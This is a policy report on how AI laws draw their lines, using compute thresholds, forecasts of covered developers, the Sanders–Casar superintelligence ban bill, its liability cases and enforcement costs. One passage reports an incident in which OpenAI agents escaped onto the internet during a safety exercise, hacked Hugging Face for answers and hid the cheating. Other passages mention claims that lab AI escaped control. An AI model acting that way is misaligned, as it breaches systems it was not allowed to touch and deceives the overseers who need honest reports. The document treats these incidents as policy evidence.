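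New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered developers who had spent more than $100 million on computing power. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the text close to California's, so it now combines the 10²⁶ threshold with the same revenue test. As a result, the act no longer covers start-ups that spend more than $100 million on computing power but have almost no sales.

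Illinois has a similar framework, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report. Under this approach, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check what they say. The report lists "which companies should be subject to these policies" among the choices that California still faces as it puts the law into practice.

All of these laws let developers cross the threshold but impose duties on those who do. A prohibition at the same threshold would require those developers to stop, so the available counts of developers with duties also count the companies whose current business would become illegal.

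### Thirty-three models from twelve developers

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, lists 33 models that it believes took at least 10²⁵ operations to train. The list ends in mid-2025. Twelve developers made these models. OpenAI made eight, Google six, Anthropic five, and Meta, Mistral, xAI, Inflection and the Chinese company Zhipu two each. ByteDance, Huawei, Nvidia and the Saudi oil company Aramco made one each. Counting models instead of developers would therefore overstate the number of regulated companies nearly threefold.

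Even the number of models depends on whether fine-tuned variants are counted separately. Epoch AI counts only the base model, so Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a single entry although people have made many variants of it. A law that treated each significant variant as a new model would cover many more models, and it would also regulate more companies if outsiders made the variants.

Some of the 33 may not belong there. Many developers do not publish their training compute, so Epoch AI estimates it, sometimes from a model's scores on standard tests. When the group tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10²⁴ operations to train, but the method gave 1.5 × 10²⁵, which would have wrongly put it above the European threshold. Epoch AI also named 22 models that it thought were probably below 10²⁵ but might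 be above it.

At 10²⁶, the list shrinks to two models with numerical estimates, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and the Claude estimate is labelled speculative. Legislators choosing a threshold usually have only guesses like these, although a regulator can demand the true figures from developers.

### Forecasts to 2028

Developers have been training larger models every year, so a fixed threshold covers more models over time. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, tried to estimate how many more.

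Kumar and Manning began with the total computing power that the world will devote to AI, because it limits how much training developers can do. Past training runs suggested growth of 6.3 times a year, while another researcher's analysis of chip supply and data-centre construction suggested 3.4 times. Kumar and Manning gave the lower figure three times as much weight, for an average of about 4.1 times a year. They assumed that in 2025 and 2026 developers would use 40 percent of this computing power to train models for release, and in 2027 and 2028 they would use 30 percent. The rest would go to experiments and to running finished models.

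Kumar and Manning then divided the training compute among models of different sizes. Very large models had used nearly all of it in the past. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, accounted for 90 percent. Kumar and Manning assumed that this pattern would continue. They also guessed what share of each year's total the largest single run would use, mostly trying values between 5 and 50 percent. At most two developers could train at the largest scale if the share were 50 percent, compared with twenty if it were 5 percent. They ran the simulation 1,000 times with different values and reported the range of the middle 90 percent of results.

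| Models trained with more than | End of 2026, median | End of 2026, range | End of 2028, median | End of 2028, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | 77 | 51 to 119 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10²⁶ operations | 24 | 12 to 38 | 81 | 45 to 148 |
| 10²⁷ operations | 2 | 0 to 5 | 27 | 9 to 56 |

These are running totals, so they include old models and each year's new ones. Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 through 2023, and every true count fell within the predicted range. They had fitted the method to data from the same years, so this test is weaker support than it seems.

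Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives similar numbers. It starts from how much developers will invest in the largest cluster, and projects about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure ranges from 61 if investment stalls to 528 if it booms. Both forecasts use Epoch's database of notable models, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The database also misses many smaller models, so the forecasts are more likely to be too low than too high for any threshold well below the frontier.

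Both forecasts count models, not companies. Epoch's list has 33 models from twelve developers, or 2.75 models per developer. If that ratio still held, Kumar and Manning's ranges for the end of 2026 would imply 19 to 43 developers above 10²⁵ and 4 to 14 above 10²⁶. Their ranges for the end of 2028 would imply 37 to 111 and 16 to 54, respectively. The true numbers may well be lower, since established developers keep adding models, which raises the number of models per developer.

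The number of developers that a particular law covers will differ from the forecast. As Kumar and Manning point out, the EU would not regulate a model that its developer offers only in China, and it is unclear whether a video generator counts as "general-purpose". But the law could also apply to a company that modifies someone else's model, and the forecast leaves such companies out.

A legislator can stop the count from growing by tying the threshold to the largest model trained so far. Kumar and Manning also forecast how many new models each year would come within a factor of ten of that model. The median is 14 to 16 in every year from 2025 to 2028, with a wide range of 6 to 35. A stable count would be easier for an agency with a fixed staff to handle. But a model can drop out of the regulated group because a competitor has trained a bigger one, even though it is no less dangerous than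 before.

A moving threshold makes little sense for a prohibition. If nobody may train a model within a factor of ten of the record, nobody can set a new record, and the threshold stays where it is. The authority would also have to know the record, which developers often keep secret.

### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

The case for a compute threshold rests on the assumption that the most capable models also have the largest training runs. Anthropic has released information about its Claude models that weakens this assumption. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, added that public estimates of its training compute had usually been too high. Many of the models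 took "considerably less" than 10²⁶ operations, according to the disclosure as quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes training after pre-training, which makes it roughly comparable with the total that California's law uses.

Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have exceeded 10²⁶ operations in training. If so, Anthropic is a frontier developer under California's definition, which requires only one such model. A count of regulated companies would then include Anthropic, even though most of its 2026 models are too small for the duties that apply to each frontier model.

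A prohibition on training runs above 10²⁶ operations would have worked less well. Anthropic could have legally trained most of its 2026 models, including some at the frontier. It is less clear whether it could have trained them without first training a larger model, because developers can use a large model to help train a smaller one.

The disclosure also bears on a dispute in Washington. In October 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, attacked a draft federal bill that he said Anthropic had written and that treats models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier models. He wrote in a post that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (reproduced in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). At the end of November he added that the threshold was about a hundredth of the roughly 10²⁷ operations used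 to train leading models, and that compliance costs could give the richest laboratories an advantage over smaller developers (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

Kaplan's figures came out four days after the second of these remarks. Most Claude models of 2026 were within a factor of ten of the proposed threshold. Sacks is right that the number of companies above 10²⁵ will grow, but the forecasts suggest several dozen worldwide by 2028, or perhaps a hundred, which is far fewer than most of Silicon Valley. His point about costs is stronger. Training a model with 10²⁵ operations takes chips worth $36 million to $120 million, or much less if the chips are rented, and a compliance department will be a noticeable expense for a start-up that can just afford this.

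Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training and falls as models improve. Each laboratory would promise not to pass a limit until it had reached a certain milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. An advantage over a compute limit is that a developer with better algorithms reaches a loss limit sooner, even with the same chips. But loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. It is also much harder for an outsider to check than the number of chips. In response to Pachocki, Kaplan supports work on shared measures but considers loss an incomplete basis for a limit.

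### Regulating companies by size or research spending

A law can apply duties to companies based on their own characteristics, such as spending more than a set amount each year on AI research and development, instead of the properties of any one model. Writing for the Carnegie Endowment in 2025, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this approach. They reasoned that many risks come from how a company behaves, including how well it protects its models from theft and how it uses them internally before release. They also expected training compute to become a worse guide to which models matter as developers got more out of smaller runs.

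Under this approach, a company counts once, however many models it makes, and all of its models are covered, including small ones and ones it never releases. Anthropic's models below 10²⁶ would therefore be covered. A university that trains one large model on a donated supercomputer would probably not be. The number of duty holders would depend on how many companies can afford research on that scale, and it would no longer rise just because chips had become faster.

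A revenue threshold is easy to check, since companies already report revenue to tax authorities, but revenue has little to do with AI. Aramco's oil sales would put it far above California's $500 million threshold, so if the state lowered its compute threshold to 10²⁵ operations, Aramco would face the heavier duties for a single model that barely exceeded the limit. Inflection, a start-up with two models on Epoch's list, would most likely escape them. Research spending is closer to the activity that worries legislators, but accountants would have to decide what counts as AI research, and a company could move some of it to a partner. California adds affiliates' revenue to the developer's own to make that kind of restructuring less useful.

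California's and New York's laws combine the two methods, using compute to identify developers and revenue to set how much each must do. This is sensible for reporting duties, but exempting small companies from a prohibition would defeat its purpose, because anyone who wanted to do what it forbids could set up a small company. A drafter can still use company size to decide who must file reports or admit inspectors, while applying the prohibition itself to everyone.

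### A ban above 10²⁴ operations

The November 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues caps training runs at 10²⁴ operations, far below any of these thresholds. It is meant to delay superintelligence until people learn how to build it safely, which could take decades.

The cap is so low mainly because nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and Scher and colleagues regard a cap that is too high as a far worse mistake than one that is too low. They also considered what developers had already done near that level. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that was close to the frontier when it came out, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Both training runs would have been illegal, though they were not far above the cap. Existing models and application-specific systems such as self-driving cars would remain in use.

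Anthropic's disclosure makes this caution look more justified than it did a year earlier. On LessWrong, backslashN called it "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on checking compute, because smaller, unmonitored clusters might suffice for dangerous work sooner than the agreements' designers had expected. Nesov answered that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. His rough guess is that even with the improved methods of 2026, a developer would need about 10²⁶ operations to match one of Anthropic's strongest models, which is 100 times what the treaty would allow.

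To enforce the cap, intelligence and police agencies would search for existing chips by combining sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, tips from whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. New chips would be easier to find because so few factories make them. Any cluster above the 16-chip limit would have to be in a monitored facility, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Their basic task would be to tell whether a chip was running an existing model or training a new one. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips will later replace some inspections.

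They rejected covering only new chips, even though these will soon far outnumber the old ones, because a secret project needs a certain number of chips, whatever share of the world's supply that is. They also thought voluntary registration would fail, since China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips.

The two countries would lead the agreement through an executive council, which could later add other members, and a technical body would coordinate the inspections. States outside the agreement could not buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. If a government or private group went ahead anyway, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project by other means. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and they propose building up to it in stages, starting with transparency measures.

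The cap also depends on the treaty's restrictions on research. Without them, the compute needed for a given level of ability would keep falling, by about a factor of three each year on the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, until ordinary home computers were powerful enough for dangerous AI. A single discovery can also bring a reduction that would otherwise take years. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. Research on entirely different kinds of AI might need far fewer chips, so the restrictions could eventually cover it too.

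### How a low threshold enlarges the regulated group

The number of models rises quickly as the threshold falls. At the end of 2023, the database that Kumar and Manning used contained 4 models above 10²⁵, 19 above 10²⁴ and 54 above 10²³. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10²³, roughly ten times as many as above 10²⁵. More than half of the 324 were too obscure for the main database, so a regulator using the 10²³ threshold would spend much of its time looking for unlisted developers.

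Some regulatory frameworks already use a fixed threshold as low as 10²³ FLOP, according to Epoch AI's data on AI models. The European Commission uses this figure as a guide to whether a model is general-purpose. The duties that follow are much lighter than those above 10²⁵ FLOP, which is probably why covering more companies has been tolerable.

The treaty's cap of 10²⁴ lies between the two levels that Epoch AI counted in 2025. Interpolating between those counts suggests that perhaps a hundred models would have exceeded the cap at that time, so the ban would have stopped a few dozen developers, most of them companies with the lawyers and staff to comply. The approval requirement, however, applies at 10²², and four H100s can do a run of that size in 100 days even on the cautious assumption. Nobody seems to have counted the people who have trained such a model, but they would include university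 groups, small companies and hobbyists.

The hardware limit would cover even more actors, because it applies to owners whether or not they train anything. Sixteen H100s fit in two ordinary AI servers. A hospital that analyses scans or a film studio that renders effects could own more than that and would have to move its chips to a monitored facility. Someone with fewer chips could stay out of the monitoring system but still need approval for a training run. It is doubtful that inspectors could find a cluster that small.

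The restrictions on research apply to individuals, whatever hardware they have. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the forbidden research. Governments would interview some of them, protect whistleblowers among their colleagues, and check that approved training runs used only methods from an approved list. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 probably covers fewer than fifteen companies. The treaty's much lower cap, with the controls needed to make it last, would extend regulation to the owners of quite modest servers and to the whole AI research profession.

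## Counting the people a capability ban binds and could reach

A capability ban binds hobbyists, professors and large laboratories from the day it takes effect, because it has no threshold for a developer to cross first. The main American example is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September 2026 and introduced on 23 September. Some of its wording changed between those dates.

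### What the bill forbids

Sanders and Casar state in the summary they published with the announcement that "no person or entity" may develop or deploy artificial superintelligence. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, described the bill more narrowly, as banning AI companies from developing machines that humans cannot control. A ban on companies would leave out universities and programmers working alone, which the summary's wording covers, and government laboratories, which it may cover.

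The bill bans any system that meets either of two definitions of superintelligence. One compares the system with people. In the September summary, a system qualified if it showed, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", abilities that "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of tasks. In the introduced version, the system must beat human performance in most domains or tasks, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. This is a large change, since one could argue that the best models of 2026 already match people across a broad range of tasks. But applying "most" requires someone to list the domains, and the result also depends heavily on whether the system is compared with an average adult or a leading specialist.

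The other definition covers a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Nobody can test for this by letting a system try, so a prosecutor would have to infer it from the system's lesser abilities.

The bill therefore bans some of those lesser abilities too. The fullest account of this part is Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article by Del Schlangen. A "superintelligence precursor characteristic" is any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, and the bill lists six. Between them, Schlangen and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) give these examples:

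- automating AI research or greatly accelerating it;
- getting around restrictions to hack into computers;
- helping someone to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- deceiving humans;
- modifying its own functions.

Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that has even one of the prohibited traits, and using the system only inside a company counts as deployment. Banning possession and funding increases the number of people bound, because the ban then covers those who keep a copy of a system or invest in its builder, as well as those who build it.

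The bill also contains an input rule. Stan reports that work on "advanced" AI systems, those trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, would have to stop at once and could not resume until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Any company building or selling advanced AI would then need a charter from the department, and would have to submit its plans before development and get approval before releasing a system to the public.

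Individuals who break the law, or try to, could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could be forced to dissolve, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

The bill is now S. 5493 in the Senate. Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report, described it as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Unfinished bills lapse when that Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs. Casar has since talked of a "skinny bill" for the new Congress, aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly design better AI systems. He thinks it might attract some Republicans.

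The best-known call for a ban is a short statement published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence to stay in place until scientists broadly agree that the work can be done safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supports it. The encyclopedia article *Superintelligence ban* lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Steve Wozniak and Richard Branson among the signatories. The statement doesn't specify who would be regulated, who would enforce the ban or who would judge when the two conditions are met. This probably made it easier for such different people to sign, but it also means a drafter can't use the statement to count the people a ban would bind.

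### The four counts for S. 5493

The sponsors would rely on treaties, allied coordination and export controls to deal with other countries. So the ban would bind at least the population of the United States, about 342 million people, plus its companies and other organisations.

Hardly any of the people bound would have to file anything on the first day, because the pause only requires developers to stop and the ban only prohibits starting. Filing duties begin once the department is set up, when charters and plans become compulsory for companies that build or sell advanced AI. Kumar and Manning's forecast of model numbers implies that 19 to 43 developers worldwide will have passed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2026, and only some of these are American. The word "sells" could enlarge the group considerably if it covers firms that resell access to another company's model or build a customer-service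 product on one. The department could then face the same uncertainty as the Commerce Department did with cloud resellers. A drafter who wants a short list should say whether resellers need a charter.

The department would decide whom to inspect. According to the sponsors' summary, its task is to monitor frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle", which suggests it would inspect the chartered companies.

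Capable actors are the hardest to count because nobody has announced a superintelligence, so any figure rests on a guess about what it would take to build one. Training compute gives a rough guide. The same forecast implies that between 4 and 14 developers will have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2026. A reasonable estimate is that about a dozen laboratories could attempt superintelligence today, with a cautious upper limit of 43 developers, the top of the range for 10²⁵. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations is a reason to take the upper limit seriously. But many developers with plenty of chips make models well behind the best, and five or fewer may have a realistic chance of success.

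Prison sentences apply to individuals, so the number of researchers also matters. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the research their treaty would forbid. Even 50,000 would be only about one for every 6,800 US residents, and many of these researchers live in other countries. Few could do much without their employer's hardware.

The ban on precursor characteristics could reach many more people than the staff of a few laboratories. If a court finds that a model with open weights can deceive humans, everyone who has downloaded the model then possesses a forbidden system. Downloading it requires no cluster or particular skill, so anyone with enough disk space could break the law.

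| Part of the bill | Persons bound | Duty holders | Capable actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | Everyone in the US | None at first | About a dozen laboratories worldwide, perhaps up to 43 |
| Ban on precursor characteristics | Everyone in the US | None at first | The same laboratories, plus anyone who can download a qualifying model |
| Pause at 10²⁵ operations | Everyone in the US | None; developers have to stop | Roughly 19 to 43 developers worldwide |
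| Charter for advanced AI | Companies that build or sell it | The same companies | Mostly the same developers; more if resellers count |

### Must an enforcer watch everyone or come too late?

The case against enforcing a capability ban runs in four steps:

1. The ban binds everyone, so anyone might break it.
2. Nobody knows what a model can do until someone has trained it.
3. An authority must therefore either watch everybody who might train a model or wait until a forbidden one exists.
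4. Watching everybody is intolerable, and waiting may be fatal, because a superintelligence might be impossible to stop.

The first step is legally true, but "might" is too broad. The relevant number, as with nuclear weapons, is how many people are able to break the law.

The second step is largely right, since scaling laws predict particular abilities poorly, though developers can test saved copies of a model during training. But it understates the difficulty in one respect, because a model's abilities can grow after pre-training. Reinforcement learning has sharply improved models' mathematics and programming, and software that lets a model search the web or run code can make it more capable without changing its weights.

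A developer can also be slow to notice what its own systems are doing. In an incident that became public in July 2026, more than a thousand OpenAI agents got onto the internet during a safety exercise. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that they hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers for their assignment, and that they tried to hide the cheating. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a September press release from Sanders's office. An outside authority without access to OpenAI's systems would probably have needed longer.

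The third step considers only two options, but there are at least three others. One is to punish attempts, as the sponsors intend. Under ordinary American principles, prosecutors could act before the forbidden system worked, but they would have to show that the defendant meant to build it and had taken a substantial step towards it. This helps against a company that openly pursues superintelligence, but not against one that builds it by accident, because an attempt requires intent.

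Officials can also test a model between training and release, as S. 2938, another Senate bill, proposes. According to a summary by Congress Docket, an unofficial tracker, developers of advanced systems would have to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request. Deploying a system without complying would cost at least $1 million a day. Testing at this point is early enough to prevent harm from public use, but too late if a model can do serious damage from inside the laboratory before release, as the OpenAI agents did.

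Defenders of a ban can answer the objection with a third possibility, which is to watch only the capable actors. A dozen laboratories are not hard to find. They have offices, investors and famous products, and the Commerce Department wrote to the largest American developers individually in January 2024. Some enforcement would also happen without inspectors. A large laboratory has to raise billions of dollars and employ hundreds of people or more, which is difficult for a project that could put its managers in prison. The prohibition on funding gives investors their own reason to refuse. Staff may report violations, and some would probably want to, since employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have publicly endorsed the bill.

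The objector can reply that a list of famous laboratories leaves out any that are hiding. To find a secret or unknown project, an authority has to look for what the project needs, which at present means chips, electricity and large training runs. The sponsors seem to accept this in practice, since the pause and the charter both apply to "advanced" systems, and the threshold for "advanced" is 10²⁵ operations. Their capability ban thus relies on an input measure to decide whom to watch.

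This reply seems right for now, but the original objection still fails, because a ban enforced with the help of an input measure is still enforced, and the people watched are still few. If somebody found a way to build the forbidden system with ordinary hardware, an input measure would no longer identify the capable actors, and enforcers would have to choose between watching everyone and acting too late. Nobody knows whether superintelligence needs training runs ten or a thousand times larger than today's, in which case this will not happen soon, or mainly a clever change to the training method, in which case it could happen quickly.

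### What an offender has to know

Violators could face 20 years in prison, so the state of mind that prosecutors must prove matters. In American criminal law, people act *knowingly* if they are aware of the facts that make their conduct criminal, and *recklessly* if they are aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and take it anyway. Schlangen reports that the bill's criminal penalties extend to reckless violations. Sanders and Casar compare their penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, but the federal ban on private nuclear weapons covers only people who take part knowingly.

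State bills differ on what makes someone liable. A Tennessee bill, as introduced in December 2025, made it a serious felony to "knowingly" train an AI to encourage suicide or to form an emotional relationship with someone, according to BillTrack50's *TN SB1493* (2025). The crime was in what the trainer taught the system to do, which is easier to prove than what the system might be capable of. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* would protect the developer of a frontier model from liability for critical harms unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly, and would require the developer to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report. Recklessness is the threshold there too, but the Illinois rule concerns harm that has already happened, while under S. 5493 a system can be illegal before it has hurt anybody.

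Three cases show how much depends on these choices. They apply general principles of American law to the published descriptions of S. 5493, and a court could reach different conclusions.

#### A firm whose model crosses the line by accident

A laboratory trains what it expects to be a routine upgrade. In testing, staff find that the model can carry out AI research without help. The company developed the system, so it is the obvious defendant, along with the executives who approved the run. Their guilt for what they did before the test depends on what they foresaw. A jury could well decide that the executives knowingly took the risk if earlier models had been approaching the same ability, but they have a good defence if it appeared without warning.

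That defence covers developing the model but not keeping it. Once the test results show that the system is forbidden, the company knowingly possesses it. According to the sponsors' summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence, so the sponsors evidently expect some companies to come forward. But a company that reports its own model also provides evidence of a crime. A drafter should set a short deadline for reporting and protect companies that meet it. Without that protection, lawyers may advise their clients not to test. The recklessness standard partly counters this, since skipping a test for fear of the result is good evidence that the company knew of the risk.

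#### A person who adds tools to an open-weight model

A hobbyist downloads a model and connects it to a web browser, a memory and a program that lets it run its own code in a loop. The combined system can break into computers, which the model could not do alone. The hobbyist has developed and now possesses a system with a precursor characteristic, and has perhaps deployed it too.

The hobbyist's liability would depend on what he knew. In 1994 the US Supreme Court heard the case of a man whose rifle could fire automatically, which made it a machine gun that he should have registered. He said he didn't know it could. The court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew of the features that brought the gun under the law. The hobbyist could make the same argument, but a recklessness standard weakens it, because prosecutors would only have to show that he was aware of a substantial risk. Someone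 who connected ordinary tools to run errands would probably escape liability, but it would be harder for someone who had boasted online of building an unstoppable hacker.

The company that published the weights may also be guilty. The September summary's definition of superintelligence includes systems that others can easily modify to have the forbidden abilities. If a court applied that test to an open model, the publisher's guilt would depend on how easy the modification was and whether the publisher had reason to expect it. Prosecuting the publisher would do little about the copies already in circulation.

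#### An academic who publishes a training method

If a professor publishes a method that lets developers train much more capable models with the same chips, and a company uses it a year later to build a superintelligence, the company is liable. The professor probably isn't, because she has not developed, possessed, funded or deployed any forbidden system. Prosecutors could charge her with helping only if they showed that she meant to help someone build one, and knowing that somebody might misuse the method would not normally be enough. Constitutional protection of speech would also make a case based on the publication alone very difficult.

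If she trained a demonstration model to show that the method works, she possesses a system and is answerable for what it can do. Otherwise a ban on systems leaves her free to publish, although her article may have done more than anything else to make the superintelligence possible. Scher and colleagues include restrictions on research in their treaty to close this gap.

### Supporters and critics

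Supporters mostly point to the companies' behaviour. In the press release, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office says OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all acknowledged that their AI has escaped control and hacked into other companies' systems. All three had earlier promised to stop or delay development if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, and the sponsors say the bill would hold them to those promises. Casar told reporters that no other industry operates through voluntary commitments based on each company's own tolerance for risk.

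Some of the support comes from inside the industry. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly, and he objects to gambling on the outcome. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely result of the present course.

ControlAI, which lobbies for such prohibitions, says it is also working with legislators in several countries. In the law firm Pinsent Masons' account of the British campaign, one supporter calls superintelligent AI a threat to national security that a sovereign country cannot allow anyone to develop. These supporters argue that a ban is necessary but say less about whom an authority would have to watch.

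Critics object to both the bill's aim and its wording. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology-policy think tank, said that banning advances in AI would be "a profound mistake" (ITIF, 2026). He expects more capable systems to speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. Casar also hopes for medical breakthroughs and says that the bill would not pause all AI. Much specialised software would fall outside it. Training AlphaFold 2, the protein-structure program, took less than a hundredth of the computing at which the pause begins. But the precursor list could still cause problems for medicine, because a model capable enough in virology to design a vaccine might also help someone design a weapon.

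Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but did not endorse the ban, calling for "a more measured approach." Earlier in September he had urged Presidents Trump and Xi to agree on a deal that each side could verify and enforce.

Schlangen's objection to the text is harder to answer. The sponsors say in their own press material that today's models can hack into computers and can automate research to build smarter AI. Both capabilities are on the precursor list. Reason concludes that, by that account, the bill would outlaw systems the leading laboratories already run. Schlangen also cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models have been improving at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because the company uses AI in its research. Whether a doubling "greatly" accelerates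 research is debatable, but the bill does not qualify "automate" in this way.

A criminal law should let people work out whether they are breaking it, even if its purpose is to stop AI at roughly today's level, as some supporters would say. "Could lead to" sets no minimum probability and no time limit. In the federal assault-weapons ban of 1994, by contrast, Congress listed particular models, described the features that made other guns illegal and capped new magazines at ten rounds. Owners and manufacturers could check a rifle against the list, and manufacturers soon sold similar rifles without the listed features. An AI ban based on named tests and scores would be clearer than S. 5493 but open to the same kind of evasion, and its fairness would depend on how reliable the tests were.

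Casar's narrower bill might avoid part of the difficulty if it prohibited an activity, such as letting AI systems design their successors without human direction. An inspector could look for this in a laboratory's records as it happened, before anyone knew what the next model could do. The drafter would still have to distinguish it from ordinary programming with an AI assistant, which is now common far beyond the leading laboratories. If the definition included all AI-written code used to train a model, many students and small firms would be breaking the law.

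## Estimating what enforcement costs

A law that made offenders of many students would cost the government nothing extra if officials left the students alone. The expense comes from watching people, searching for those who hide, keeping records for a regulator and stopping work that was harmless. A rough yearly estimate adds these together:

total cost = (number watched × cost of watching each) + search cost + compliance cost + harmless work stopped

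The *number watched*, meaning the number of persons inspected, rises when a drafter sets a low threshold or regulates a crowded stage of the supply chain, such as cloud resale. The *cost of watching each* depends on what an inspector has to determine. Comparing a chip maker's shipments with its sales records is bookkeeping, but deciding whether an unreleased model could automate AI research takes specialists with access to the model. A capability ban therefore raises this cost even if officials watch fewer companies.

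*Search cost* is the money spent finding people whom the authority should be watching but isn't. Under an input rule on chips, most of it is spent tracing smuggled or resold chips. Under a capability ban, it is spent finding secret projects, and it grows with the number of people who could plausibly be running one.

*Compliance cost* falls on the duty holders, so broadly worded input rules raise it most. It includes the time companies spend waiting for permission. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 gives about 30,500 export licence applications in the calendar year and an average processing time of 62 days. That adds up to more than 5,000 years of waiting, presumably mostly for lawful sales.

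*Harmless work stopped* covers safe models that exceed a compute cap and projects that companies drop because their lawyers cannot tell whether a ban applies. Low caps and vague capability bans stop more of this work. This effect of enforcement is the hardest to measure because nobody keeps records of research that never began.

### What the US export-control agency spends

The head of the Bureau of Industry and Security told Congress that its enforcement unit had 299 positions and $122 million in fiscal 2026, or about $410,000 per position (Kessler, *FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). New positions cost more. The Commerce Department wanted nearly $152 million for 290 more agents and 23 support staff, or about $485,000 each, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). A year earlier, the Bureau had requested 226 positions at about $470,000 each in its *BIS FY2026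 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025). Half a million dollars a year per added position is therefore a reasonable planning figure.

The price of an inspection is less certain. In fiscal 2025 the Bureau completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, nearly all of them visits after delivery to see whether goods were where the buyer had promised. The enforcement unit received $87 million that year (Peters 2026, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*). That works out to about $47,000 per check, but this is an upper bound, because the same money also paid for investigations that led to 65 convictions. Many of those convictions had nothing to do with chips, such as those of a fentanyl dealer and people who smuggled guns to Mexico.

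Counting only the officers who make the visits gives a lower cost per check. Officers stationed abroad carried out about 88 percent of the checks. Kessler counted 25 enforcement officials overseas in 2026. If there were as many the year before, they averaged about 65 checks each. At half a million dollars per officer, each check would cost less than $8,000.

The Bureau's leaders consider the unit far too small. Kessler said it should be "orders of magnitude larger", although he asked Congress only for enough to make it about two and a quarter times its present size. GAO, the congressional auditor, found that the Bureau had no long-term workforce plan, so the right size is hard to judge. One case supports Kessler. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. At the price Scher and colleagues give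 for H100s, that sum would buy about 80,000, enough for at least two simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ operations.

Officials also say that enforcement pays for itself. Peters compares the $87 million with $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution. But a fine moves money from a company to the Treasury without making inspections any cheaper. Fines are also an unreliable source of income, since a single settlement with the software company Cadence supplied half of the year's penalties.

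### What nuclear inspectors spend

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is a closer model for an international ban. In 2023 it had a regular safeguards budget of €162 million, plus €28 million in extra contributions. It covered 1,367 nuclear facilities and other locations with that money, or about €139,000 per site. The IAEA says about 275 of its 870 safeguards staff are inspectors. The others include people who analyse samples, read satellite images and maintain equipment.

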